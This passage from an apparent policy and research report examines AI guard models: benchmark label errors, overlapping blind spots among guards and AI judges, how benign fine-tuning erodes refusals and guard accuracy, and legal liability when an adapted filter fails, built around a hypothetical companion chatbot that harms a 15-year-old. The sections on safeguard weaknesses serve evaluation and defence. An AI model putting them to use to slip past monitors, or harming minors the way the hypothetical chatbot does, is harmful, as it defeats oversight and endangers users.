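All of these scores depend on the test's labels being right, and people often disagree about those labels. For *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators chose whether a system should allow, warn about, review or refuse each request or answer, and they agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 items. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), people sorted posts into hateful, offensive and neutral, and their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

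HaloGuard's developers examined the harmful prompts their model seemed to miss and concluded that most of the apparent misses were mistakes in the benchmarks. They have an interest in that conclusion, but the disagreement among annotators makes it believable. If they are right, published miss rates for the best guard models are too high.

Wrong labels can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts labelled harmful, but 60 of them are actually harmless. Guard A catches 900 of the 940 harmful prompts and lets all 60 harmless ones through. Guard B catches 870 of the harmful prompts and flags 50 of the harmless ones. The test counts A's 60 correct decisions as misses and B's 50 false alarms as catches, so A has a recall of 90% and B has 92%. With the labels corrected, A's recall is 96% and B's is 93%.

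Studies of image recognition show that correcting a benchmark can change model rankings a little or a lot. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrected part of a difficult benchmark, and models in the top ten moved by no more than two places. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected a test of whether models see objects that aren't there, and some of the leading models dropped to the bottom. Corrections change the rankings most when only some models have learned the original annotators' habits.

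That is a real possibility for guard models. HaloGuard's developers drew on the training portions of WildGuard, Aegis and ToxicChat, three public collections of labelled prompts, and tested on the test portions of the same collections. Of the open models compared, only HaloGuard's larger model had a better average score than its smaller one. Some of that lead may come from learning how those collections' annotators label prompts, which wouldn't help a developer with different users and rules.

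Relabelling everything is expensive, so researchers often use AI for it. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) used three language models to relabel samples from nine safety datasets. The researchers accepted a label if all three models agreed, which settled 20,133 samples, and sent the rest to people. This saves a lot of work, but nobody checks cases where all three models make the same mistake.

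### Shared ancestors

Guard models from different companies often contain the same materials. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) traces several of these connections, and other developers' reports describe more.

| Shared material | Guard models that use it |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen models | Qwen Guard, DynaGuard, DuoGuard, HaloGuard, one version of PolyGuard |
| Meta's Llama models | Llama Guard, Aegis, Nemotron Safety Guard, GuardReasoner |
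| WildGuard's training data | WildGuard, PolyGuard, AprielGuard, GLiGuard, Opir, HaloGuard |
| NVIDIA's Aegis data | Aegis, Nemotron Safety Guard, Opir, HaloGuard |

NVIDIA made its first Aegis guard by training Llama Guard further on NVIDIA's own data. *ThinkGuard* (2025) gives examples of the Aegis guard's output and finds that it behaves much like Llama Guard. NVIDIA's Aegis data, like Llama Guard's, also includes entries from Anthropic's preference data, according to *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026). A company that runs Llama Guard and Aegis together may therefore not be getting two independent checks.

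Labels can also pass from one AI system to another. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that WildGuard's developers filtered prompts through moderation services before people checked the labels. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) trained its model on WildGuard's data and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to add the type of harm to each unsafe sample. *Protect* (2025) used a larger model to revise noisy labels and checked a sample of the changes. These methods can correct many human mistakes, but every guard model trained on the resulting labels may inherit the labelling model's mistakes.

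The MLCommons list of hazards gives guard models shared categories rather than shared examples. A common list lets developers compare guard models, and a company can replace one with another without redesigning its reports. But testers use the list too. Suleymanov and colleagues, for example, had three people label a set of chatbot replies by the MLCommons policy. A guard model that follows the same list can do well on such a test and still miss every harm the list leaves out, such as the false story about jobs. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from the rules of each field.

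Guard models derived from the same model family can perform very differently. Qwen Guard, DynaGuard and DuoGuard all come from Qwen models, but they caught 73%, 57% and 24% of the threats in the test by Harsh and colleagues. Measuring how much their mistakes overlap requires comparing their verdicts on each sample.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studied AI models in general, measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one large collection of questions, every pair agreed more often than the 12.7% expected from random guessing. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although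 neither company had announced any connection. Published records of how models are related can therefore miss close connections.

Some of this agreement comes from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, a complication that Jo and colleagues also found in such data. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to allow for it. They had 38 models answer ten families of benchmarks, with five attempts at each question. For each pair of models, they took the cases where at least one was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They used the other 36 models to estimate how often this would happen by chance. If a pair shares 30 wrong answers in 100 such cases, and 10 would be expected by chance, the score is (30 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 0.22. A score of 0 means no more overlap than expected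 by chance.

The researchers also found a way to predict how much models' wrong answers overlap without a labelled test. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended requests and measured how well two models' answers compress together in a single file, since answers with common patterns compress better. They adjusted for length and the mix of characters. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmark families, although the correlation was modest, at about −0.22. Groups of five models chosen to differ in this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. Differences in the meaning of the answers didn't help once the researchers accounted for this measure.

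The overlap varies by task. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) had five models search computer logs for signs of a break-in. They raised 37 distinct false alarms, only one of which came from more than one model. A model searching logs can wrongly flag any of thousands of harmless entries, whereas a guard model only chooses between safe and unsafe.

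*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a study of AI agents, comes closest to measuring overlap between safeguards. Yang collected 560 actions that a safeguard should block, such as deleting a company's database. General chat models judged each action, and a separate set of 174 fixed rules searched the action's text for dangerous patterns.

| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Missed by both in the test |
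|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second AI judge caught only about half of what the first one missed. The fixed rules performed worse alone but worked better in combination with the first judge, which fits the theory that safeguards with different methods complement each other.

The two judges' figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.43. In the earlier example, the shared filter became the better choice at a correlation of just 0.10, even for harms that grow with the square of the number of failures. If home-made filters overlap anywhere near as much as these judges, the case for variety is considerably weaker. But most of Yang's judges came from one vendor, nobody was trying to fool them, and the actions they judged differ from chat messages.

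Shared difficulty also explains part of the overlap here, though Yang could not determine how much. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examined several defences around a single chatbot. Two detectors inside the same network had a correlation of 0.65, and the study's baseline predicted nearly all of it.

### The missing test of guard models

No published study seems to have measured how often guard models from different makers miss the same messages, but results from Harsh and colleagues set some limits on the overlap. Llama Guard 4 missed 67% of the unsafe samples and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 75%. Those shares add up to 142%, so both models must have missed at least 42% of the samples. Qwen Guard missed 16% and NVIDIA's Nemotron model missed 23%, so the share missed by both could be anywhere from zero to 16%. Anyone with the models' saved verdicts could calculate the actual overlap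 in minutes.

A better test would need new messages, because the guard models may have learned from the public ones. Several people should label each message, and the researchers should record where the labelers disagree. About 2,000 harmful messages would be enough for a useful comparison. Two guard models that each miss 10% of them would both miss about 20 of the same messages if their errors were independent, and nearly 100 if their errors overlapped as much as those of Yang's judges. The test would need at least as many harmless messages to show whether the same users are blocked everywhere.

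The researchers would have to adjust each guard model to the same false alarm rate, say 5%. Otherwise two lenient models would appear to share blind spots only because both let most things through. They should also run every model twice, once with its maker's rules and once with a common policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that detailed rules made different models' decisions more alike, particularly on borderline posts. Companies that paste OpenAI's teen policies into different guard models may therefore get less variety than they expect.

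Comparing existing guard models would show how much they overlap, but not why. To find the cause, researchers could train small guard models themselves, some with the same base model and different data, and others with the same data and different base models. If the data turned out to matter most, a developer choosing a second guard model should consider what it was trained on before considering which company made it.

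### What further training does to safety behaviour

Many developers fine-tune a released model on their own examples. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that this can weaken a chatbot's refusals even when all the examples are harmless. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce the model's safety behaviour, and ordinary examples don't train the model to keep that behaviour.

Later work has confirmed the result on newer models. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples caused severe damage. Research reviewed in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to do the most harm. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two chatbots trained on school mathematics problems lost a substantial part of their safety behaviour, though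 less than after training on harmful examples. A method that protects the parts of the model involved in refusing preserved much more of that behaviour.

Screening the examples with a guard model doesn't solve the problem. *DataShield* (2026) cites evidence that Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service fail to detect the examples that cause the damage, because those examples contain nothing harmful. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a way to find some of them by looking for harmless examples that resemble harmful ones inside the model.

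Training on harmless data can weaken guard models too. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) trained three of them on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. They then tested the models on 20 harmful prompts and counted refusals by searching the output for words of refusal. The refusal rate of IBM's Granite Guardian fell from 85% to 0%, and WildGuard's fell from 35% to 5%. Llama Guard 3 changed less, though measurements inside the model showed that it had become somewhat worse at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. When the researchers added a safeguard during training, Granite Guardian still refused 75% of the prompts.

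This is weak evidence about what happens in practice. WildGuard went from refusing seven of the 20 prompts to refusing one. Alpaca teaches a model to answer questions, while a developer adapting a guard model would normally train it on labelled messages. Counting refusals is also a poor way to measure a guard model, because its job is to label prompts. After training, all of Granite Guardian's answers were neither refusals nor compliance, which suggests that it had partly lost the ability to give the right kind of answer. The internal measurements point to a deeper loss, because they no longer separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

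A developer would probably notice a collapse like Granite Guardian's. For example, a product that uses Mozilla.ai's library, which counts unreadable verdicts as violations, would start blocking everything. A partial loss is more dangerous because the guard model still returns readable verdicts and may score better than before on the developer's own examples. To detect it, the developer has to rerun tests for all the harms the original model covered, including those missing from its own examples. Editing the policy of a model like gpt-oss-safeguard avoids this risk because the model doesn't change.

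## Legal texts: who answers for an adapted version

Editing a policy leaves the guard model unchanged, but it can still remove a protection someone needed. Suppose a six-person company in Vienna makes a companion app, in which users chat with an invented character, and markets it to people aged 14 and over. The character runs on another developer's open chat model. To filter the chats, the company downloads gpt-oss-safeguard and OpenAI's teen policies. It drops the policy on romantic or violent roleplay because that policy blocks too many conversations, translates the other five into German, and launches the app. Over several weeks, the character draws a 15-year-old girl into a violent romance, and she needs psychiatric treatment as a result.

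Her parents could try to hold four parties responsible: the company, OpenAI as maker of the safeguard, the developer of the chat model, and the site that hosts the files. Who is responsible depends a lot on what failed. The missing roleplay policy might have caught these chats. The translation may also have made a rule less clear, or the guard model may have missed a message that one of the remaining policies clearly forbids.

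### What an "as is" clause covers

OpenAI released the guard model and the policies under the widely used Apache 2.0 licence. Under SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), the maker provides the work "as is" and gives no warranty that it suits any particular purpose. Whoever uses the work has to judge whether it is appropriate and takes on the risk. A second clause excludes the maker's liability for damages, even if someone had warned the maker that they were possible.

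That exclusion applies to damages owed "to You", and "You" means a person or organisation using the permissions in the licence. The company in Vienna fits this definition because it copied and translated the files. The girl only used an app and never accepted the licence, so the licence can't take away her claims against anyone. The exclusion matters if the company has to pay her and then tries to recover the money from OpenAI.

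Even between the company and OpenAI, the exclusion does not apply where the law requires otherwise, and the licence gives deliberate and grossly negligent acts as examples. If OpenAI had known that the guard model ignored German text and had hidden this, a court might well refuse to let it rely on the clause. If the company guarantees to its customers, such as schools, that the app is safe, the licence requires it to do so at its own expense and to protect OpenAI against claims arising from that guarantee.

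Anyone who passes on modified files has to mark them as changed. The next developer would then know that the German policies differ from the originals, but not how. They wouldn't learn from the notice that a sixth policy is missing, because leaving out a file doesn't modify the others. If the company keeps the policies on its own server, it isn't passing them on, so it doesn't need a notice.

OpenAI's descriptions of the policies also put responsibility on the developer. Its announcement called developers "best positioned to understand the risks" of their products. But OpenAI also invited them to adapt the policies and translate them into other languages, so it would find it hard to argue that a German version was unforeseeable.

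### Duties along the supply chain

Regulators enforce the EU's AI Act, and a breach can lead to a fine, but the act doesn't itself entitle an injured person to compensation. It determines who must test, document and warn, and places the heaviest duties on the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that marks pupils' exams or selects job applicants.

The European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, sets out three ways a company can become the provider of a system it did not build: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A school supplier that turned a general chatbot into an exam marker, for example, would take over the provider's duties for that version.

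The original provider would then have to help. Under the 2026 amendments, this includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the new provider access for testing, which are the things a small company most needs from a large one. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious lawyer would put that in every set of terms, so the small company would get no help.

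None of this is likely to help the girl, because a text-based companion app isn't on the act's list of high-risk uses. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the duties for listed uses don't begin until 2 December 2027. For now, the company's main duty under the act is to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. The act also bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. A regulator could investigate the app under that ban, but a missing filter alone would be weak evidence of exploitation.

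Makers of free components have even fewer duties. A supplier of parts for a high-risk system normally has to agree in writing what information and assistance it will provide, but this doesn't apply to tools and components publicly available under an open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. *Recital 89*, part of the act's explanatory introduction, only encourages makers of exempt components to publish documentation such as model cards.

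OpenAI's policies are probably exempt as components, but gpt-oss-safeguard is harder to classify. It generates text and derives from general language models, which suggests it is a general-purpose model. But its intended job is narrow, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* recommends it for classifying content against a policy the developer supplies. The closest example in the Commission's guidance is a model that can only transcribe speech, which does not count as general-purpose however much computation went into it. A guard model that can still hold a conversation is less limited than a transcription model.

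### The one-third test

If a guard model counts as general-purpose, a company that retrains it may become the provider of a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the company as the provider if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models). They judge this mainly by computation. As a rule of thumb, a modification is significant if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

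A common estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold of one third is 2 × 10²³. If the company in Vienna retrains this model on 50,000 chat messages of 200 tokens each and goes through them three times, it processes 30 million tokens and uses 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. The threshold is about 110,000 times higher. To reach it, the company would have to train on more than three trillion tokens.

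If a developer doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation the original model took, the threshold for a model without systemic risk is a third of 10²³ operations. This is lower than the threshold in the example but still more than 18,000 times what the company used. The European Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet its criterion, which it designed mainly for the future. A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them.

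Computation is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety. Fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can badly weaken a chatbot's refusals, and the company's most consequential decision, dropping a policy, involved no training. The company remains the provider of its app and must meet any duties that apply to that role, but it doesn't become the provider of the guard model or the chat model. The hosting site doesn't either, because the guidelines assign that role to whoever develops a model and uploads it.

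The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, and they don't apply to liability law. Staying below the one-third threshold therefore doesn't protect the company against a lawsuit.

Open-source general-purpose models have their own exemption. Unless the model poses a systemic risk, its provider doesn't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or prepare documentation for developers who build on it. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The company in Vienna could therefore be entitled to more information about the websites used to train the chat model than about how the model behaves with teenagers. The exemption does require public information about the model's capabilities and limitations, which partly closes this gap if the provider takes the requirement seriously.

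A model that is free to download qualifies for this exemption only if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The licence may include proportionate safety restrictions, but it can't require separate permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences require such permission above 700 million monthly users, so Meta could not rely on the exemption for a model released under them.

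### Liability without fault from December 2026

A different law, the new Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024), covers compensation for products marketed after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product under the directive, whether people download it or use it over a network, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The damage can include psychological harm if a doctor certifies it, so the girl's treatment could qualify.

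A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable behaviour, including that of children, and a warning can't make a defective product safe. The company could not escape liability by telling users in its terms to avoid violent roleplay, because it sells a companion app to 14-year-olds, some of whom will predictably try it. On these facts, the girl has a fairly strong claim against the company.

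Careful testing would not necessarily protect the company from liability. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That standard is objective, so a company of six could not rely on the defence just because it couldn't afford a test that a larger company could have run. EU countries may also restrict this defence.

The claim against OpenAI is much less certain. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, and the original maker isn't. For example, a company that builds a volunteer's guard model into its product is liable for faults it didn't create.

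OpenAI is a company, but it charges nothing for gpt-oss-safeguard. The directive covers products that a business gives away in the course of its commercial activity, for example in a sponsorship campaign. One could argue that free safeguards serve a similar purpose, since they make developers more likely to build on OpenAI's models. But the European Parliament and Council list charging a price or collecting personal data as the signs that open-source software is commercial, and downloading the files requires neither. No court has decided the question.

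The policies may also not count as a product, because under the directive information isn't one. In 2021, the Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper's health column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product merely because it contained bad advice. OpenAI could compare its policies to the column, since they are written text that a developer may use or ignore. But a guard model applies the text automatically, much as a program follows its settings. Whether the policies are a product is therefore also an open question. The answer makes little difference to the company, because its app is a product either way.

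The directive also treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then markets it, as the manufacturer of the new version. Where safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Translation would be a doubtful case because OpenAI invited it, but retraining the guard model until it stopped recognising threats would more clearly qualify.

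The company is already the manufacturer of its app, so this rule matters mostly for what remains of OpenAI's responsibility. A maker of components isn't liable if the fault lies in the design of the finished product. The outcome would probably differ according to the cause:

| What failed | The company | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| No rule covered roleplay, because the company had dropped it | Liable if the app is defective | Strong defence, because the fault is in the app's design |
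| The translation changed the meaning of a rule | Liable if the app is defective | Good defence, though it had invited translations |
| The guard model missed a message that a correctly translated rule forbids | Liable if the app is defective, even if its own tests showed no fault | Possibly liable, if the model is defective and its release was commercial |

The third row depends on how good a free filter has to be. For products meant to prevent damage, such as smoke alarms, the directive makes failure to prevent it relevant to whether the product is defective. A smoke alarm that missed one fire in ten would be unacceptable, but every guard model misses some harmful messages. A court would have to decide what miss rate the public is entitled to expect. The existence of a better guard model wouldn't be enough to show that the filter was defective.

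The developer of the chat model faces the same questions about free supply and also supplied the part that wrote the harmful replies. It could argue that violent romance is acceptable in fiction for adults, and that the company chose to offer the model to children. Hosting sites face less legal risk. Putting free software on an open repository normally doesn't count as marketing it, and an online marketplace is liable only in limited cases, such as when buyers reasonably believe it is the seller.

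Shared safeguards could also spread legal risk. A court may find a product defective without examining its actual fault if another product from the same production series has already been proven defective. Copies of a guard model are identical, so a judgment about one copy might help people harmed through hundreds of other apps. Defendants would reply that each app uses different policies and has different users. No one knows how courts will apply an idea from factory production to downloaded software.

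The girl in Vienna has a more immediate difficulty, which is that she can't rely on the directive directly against a private company. A directive binds governments, which then have to pass national laws. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the consultation on Austria's bill had closed on 12 November and that the government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Until it does, Austrian courts have to apply the old law, interpreted in line with the directive as far as possible.

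### Open-source stewards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices, and has a category for organisations that look after free software without selling it. Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* defines an "open-source software steward" as an organisation other than the manufacturer that provides sustained support for free software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain serious security incidents, but authorities can't fine them for breaches of the act.

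The nonprofit ROOST might fit this description for the moderation tools it maintains. OpenAI fits it badly for gpt-oss-safeguard, because OpenAI made the model itself. The act also imposes no manufacturer's duties on OpenAI if the release isn't commercial. The act's final text was a response to fears that publishing any code could bring legal obligations and fines. OpenForum Europe (2023) welcomed a clarification that supplying free software "not monetised by their manufacturers" isn't a commercial activity. The Product Liability Directive's introduction has no equally clear sentence, so the same free release might fall outside the act but inside the directive.

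The Commission addressed the question of where monetisation begins in 80 pages of guidance in 2026. According to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*, paid enterprise editions and services that earn money through the software count as commercial. The CRA would probably cover a company that gives away an agent runtime and sells support for it.

This act would do little for the girl in any case, because it deals with security flaws that attackers can exploit, not with a guard model's misjudgement of a roleplay. It is much more relevant to a runtime such as OpenShell. The act will also require manufacturers who find a vulnerability in a free component to report it to the component's maintainer, which addresses a gap that the Debian key fault exposed. The first reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of the others follow in December 2027.

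### American law on suppliers of parts

If the girl lived in California, her parents could sue the company for negligence, product liability or both. In a negligence case, the court would ask whether the company took reasonable care. Dropping the roleplay policy because it blocked too much, without replacing it, looks careless. Writing and testing a narrower rule for teenagers would have given the company a real defence. Under the European directive, the same effort would help the company much less.

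American courts often follow the Restatements, summaries of the law written by a body of judges, professors and lawyers. Under the Restatement on product liability, the supplier of a part is liable if the part itself is defective, or if the supplier substantially participates in fitting it into the finished product and this causes a defect in the product. Publishing the same files for everyone is hardly participation in designing one app. OpenAI's position would be much weaker if its engineers had helped the company decide which policies to keep.

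California's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012). A sailor's family sued the makers of pumps and valves for navy ships over asbestos in parts that other companies had made. The court held that a manufacturer generally isn't liable for harm from other companies' products, unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it took part in creating the dangerous combination. OpenAI would argue that the chat model and the company's decision caused the harm. The parents would answer that a filter exists to control what another product does, so its maker can't claim to have no interest in the combination, as a valve maker can.

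Giving a safeguard away doesn't by itself rule out liability in America either. The Restatement covers businesses that hand out free products to promote other commercial activity. Under another, old rule, someone who takes on a service needed to protect a third person, even without payment, can be liable for doing it carelessly if this increases the danger or if people relied on the service. The company's reliance on the guard model seems to fit. But the rule concerns services that one party provides to another, and a court might not consider a public download such a service.

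American law also distinguishes between information and products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected claims by two people who needed liver transplants after consulting an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eating poisonous ones. It held that the ideas in a book aren't a product, but added that software which fails to do what it was designed for might be different. OpenAI's six policies are closer to the encyclopedia, and its guard model to the software. No court appears to have ruled on either kind of safeguard.

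Courts have begun to deal with companion apps. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of a lawsuit proceed against Character Technologies, the maker of a companion chatbot. The mother of a 14-year-old boy had sued after he died by suicide. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its messages. She also let the mother proceed against Google as a supplier of components, based on the allegation that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

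That ruling supports suing a supplier further up the chain, but only if the supplier was closely involved. The judge also had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, as courts do at this stage. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether Google was responsible.

### What recent American statutes add

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Because the law includes modification, it clearly covers companies that adapt a model. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party was more at fault.

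Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. These duties fall on whoever offers the chatbot to the public, however small the operator, and downloading a safeguard from OpenAI doesn't transfer them.

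The best-known state laws on advanced AI hardly affect this case. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. A company of six is far outside the scope of both laws. They do cover OpenAI, but they focus on catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, and don't give injured individuals a new right to sue.

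The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026. That wording fits an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer better than it fits a guard model, because failing to flag a message is not obviously an action against anyone. If the draft became law, a court might still have to decide whether the responsible model was the one that wrote the harmful reply or the one that failed to flag it.

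### Would liability end free releases?

Defenders of the exemptions argue that makers would stop releasing safeguards if they had to answer for every use. Their reasoning is sound but incomplete. If 500 apps use the same guard model and a fault in it leads to ten claims of €50,000 per app, the maker would owe €250 million for something that earned it nothing. A company that sells a filter can raise its price or buy insurance to cover such losses, but the maker of a free one can only accept the risk or withdraw the release. Existing copies would remain available even after a withdrawal.

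This argument is strongest for volunteers and small nonprofits. It is weaker for OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA, which get reputation, influence and business from their releases and could afford insurance. Nobody seems to have measured how many releases liability would prevent. When the EU's legislators drafted the exemptions, they accepted that liability could discourage releases, but that doesn't show how large the effect would be.

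Critics object that a small developer has to answer for a model it can't realistically examine. Suppose the company in Vienna wants to check whether the guard model misses about 2% of harmful German messages. To measure the rate to within one percentage point, it needs roughly 750 such messages for each policy, written the way teenagers write and labelled by someone qualified. A company that adopted free policies because it had no safety staff won't have that test set, whereas OpenAI could run the test once for everybody.

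A common principle in the economics of law is to put the cost of an accident on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. By that standard, the company should answer for dropping the roleplay policy, because it knew what it was removing and who its users were, and OpenAI could have done nothing about it. OpenAI should answer for a hidden weakness in the guard model's German, which it could have prevented more cheaply than the company. Yet if OpenAI's release isn't commercial, European law puts the cost of both on the company.

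The defenders reasonably reply that the company earns money from the app, can add a second filter, and can decide not to sell companionship to 14-year-olds. If it could pass the cost to the filter's maker whenever the filter failed, it would have less reason to take either precaution. The maker also can't know whether its filter will end up in a cooking forum or a companion app.

In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to get evidence and prove causation in fault-based cases. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by late October the parties that usually support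 the Commission's president disagreed over reviving such rules. A Green member who favoured them said "we never call it innovative" if a phone charger explodes in your house.

A duty to disclose known faults would be a sensible compromise. The 2026 amendments already require the original provider of some AI systems to tell its successor about known failure modes, but only when the new system is high-risk. Extending this to free safeguards from large companies would take them little work, because they already have the test results, and volunteers would have almost nothing to report. A maker could then keep its exemption by publishing the languages its guard model handles poorly, but would lose it for hiding a serious weakness it knew about.

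Disclosure wouldn't pay for the girl's treatment, though. A company of six may have no assets beyond its app, and a successful claim could make it insolvent. Her lawyers would then have a strong reason to pursue OpenAI and the developer of the chat model, even if the case against them was weak. Compulsory insurance for companion apps aimed at minors would give her someone to collect from without making free software developers pay. Before setting a price, insurers would also want to know which safety policies a company had removed.

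## Minimum standards: do developers stop at the floor?

When OpenAI announced the teen policies, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media welcomed them as a "meaningful safety floor". One fear is that developers who would have built something better will adopt the free policies and stop there.

A floor can help most products and still hold back the best ones. Suppose 100 companies make chatbots for teenagers. Without the free policies, 70 would have no filter for teenage risks, 20 would have a poor one, and 10 would have a better one than OpenAI's. If all 100 adopt the policies unchanged, 90 products are better than they would have been and 10 are worse. Teenagers who use those 10 lose protection, and other companies lose the chance to copy what the 10 would have invented. Download counts and other adoption figures can't measure this loss.

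### How a floor could become a ceiling

The simplest reason to stop at the floor is to save money, but the saving lowers protection only if the money leaves the safety budget. Suppose a company has set aside €40,000 for a specialist to write safety rules for its homework assistant. Once free policies exist, it may spend the money on advertising instead. According to ROOST Model Community's *Office Hours* (2026), the policies should work "as-is" but should also show developers how to write a good policy. A company that uses them to learn how to write its own could spend the same €40,000 on risks the policies leave out, such as pupils handing in essays the assistant wrote.

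Customers' checklists could have a similar effect. A school might ask on its purchasing form whether a product has a recognised safety filter for teenagers. A company that pasted in the six policies can answer yes, and so can one that added three more and hired a reviewer. If the school asks nothing else about safety, the extra work doesn't help the second company win the contract.

Courts could also treat common practice as good enough. If nearly every companion app uses the same six policies, a company sued over a missed message can argue that it took the usual precautions. If judges accepted this argument, doing more would bring no legal benefit.

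Tests can hold developers back too. OpenAI recommends checking any edit against its own computer-generated test examples. Suppose a company extends the roleplay policy to flag characters who tell teenagers to drop their friends. If the examples include no such messages, the extension won't improve the score. If they include some and label them acceptable, the company loses points for every one it flags. The test then rewards leaving the policy alone, much as using Perspective to both filter and grade text rewarded Perspective's mistakes. A company can avoid this by adding its own examples.

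Some evidence suggests that safety work concentrates on the most closely watched harms. Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and found that they had improved at handling explicit suicide and self-harm content, but judged them unsafe for the wider range of teenagers' mental health conditions. This may be because companies work towards the test they expect, or because they sensibly started with the deadliest problem.

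### Why a minimum might improve the best products

In 1979, Hayne Leland analysed markets where sellers know the quality of a product and buyers don't. Buyers will pay only for the quality they expect on average, so sellers of good products leave because they can't recover their costs. A legal minimum removes the worst products, which can make the market as a whole better off. Leland also concluded that an industry setting its own minimum will probably set it too high, since a demanding rule keeps competitors out. That reasoning hardly applies to OpenAI's policies, which keep nobody out because they are voluntary and free.

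*Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) examines how a minimum standard affects companies that already exceed it. In the model, companies choose their quality and then compete on price. When a minimum forces the lower-quality company to improve, the two products become more alike, and customers switch more readily for a lower price. The higher-quality company therefore raises its own quality to stay distinct.

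The effect is modest in a simple version of the model, where customers differ only in how much they will pay for quality and the cost of quality rises with its square. Without a minimum, the weaker product has a quality of 4.8 and the better one 25.3. A minimum of 8 leads the maker of the better product to raise its quality to 26.0, while competition lowers its price from 10.8 to 9.7.

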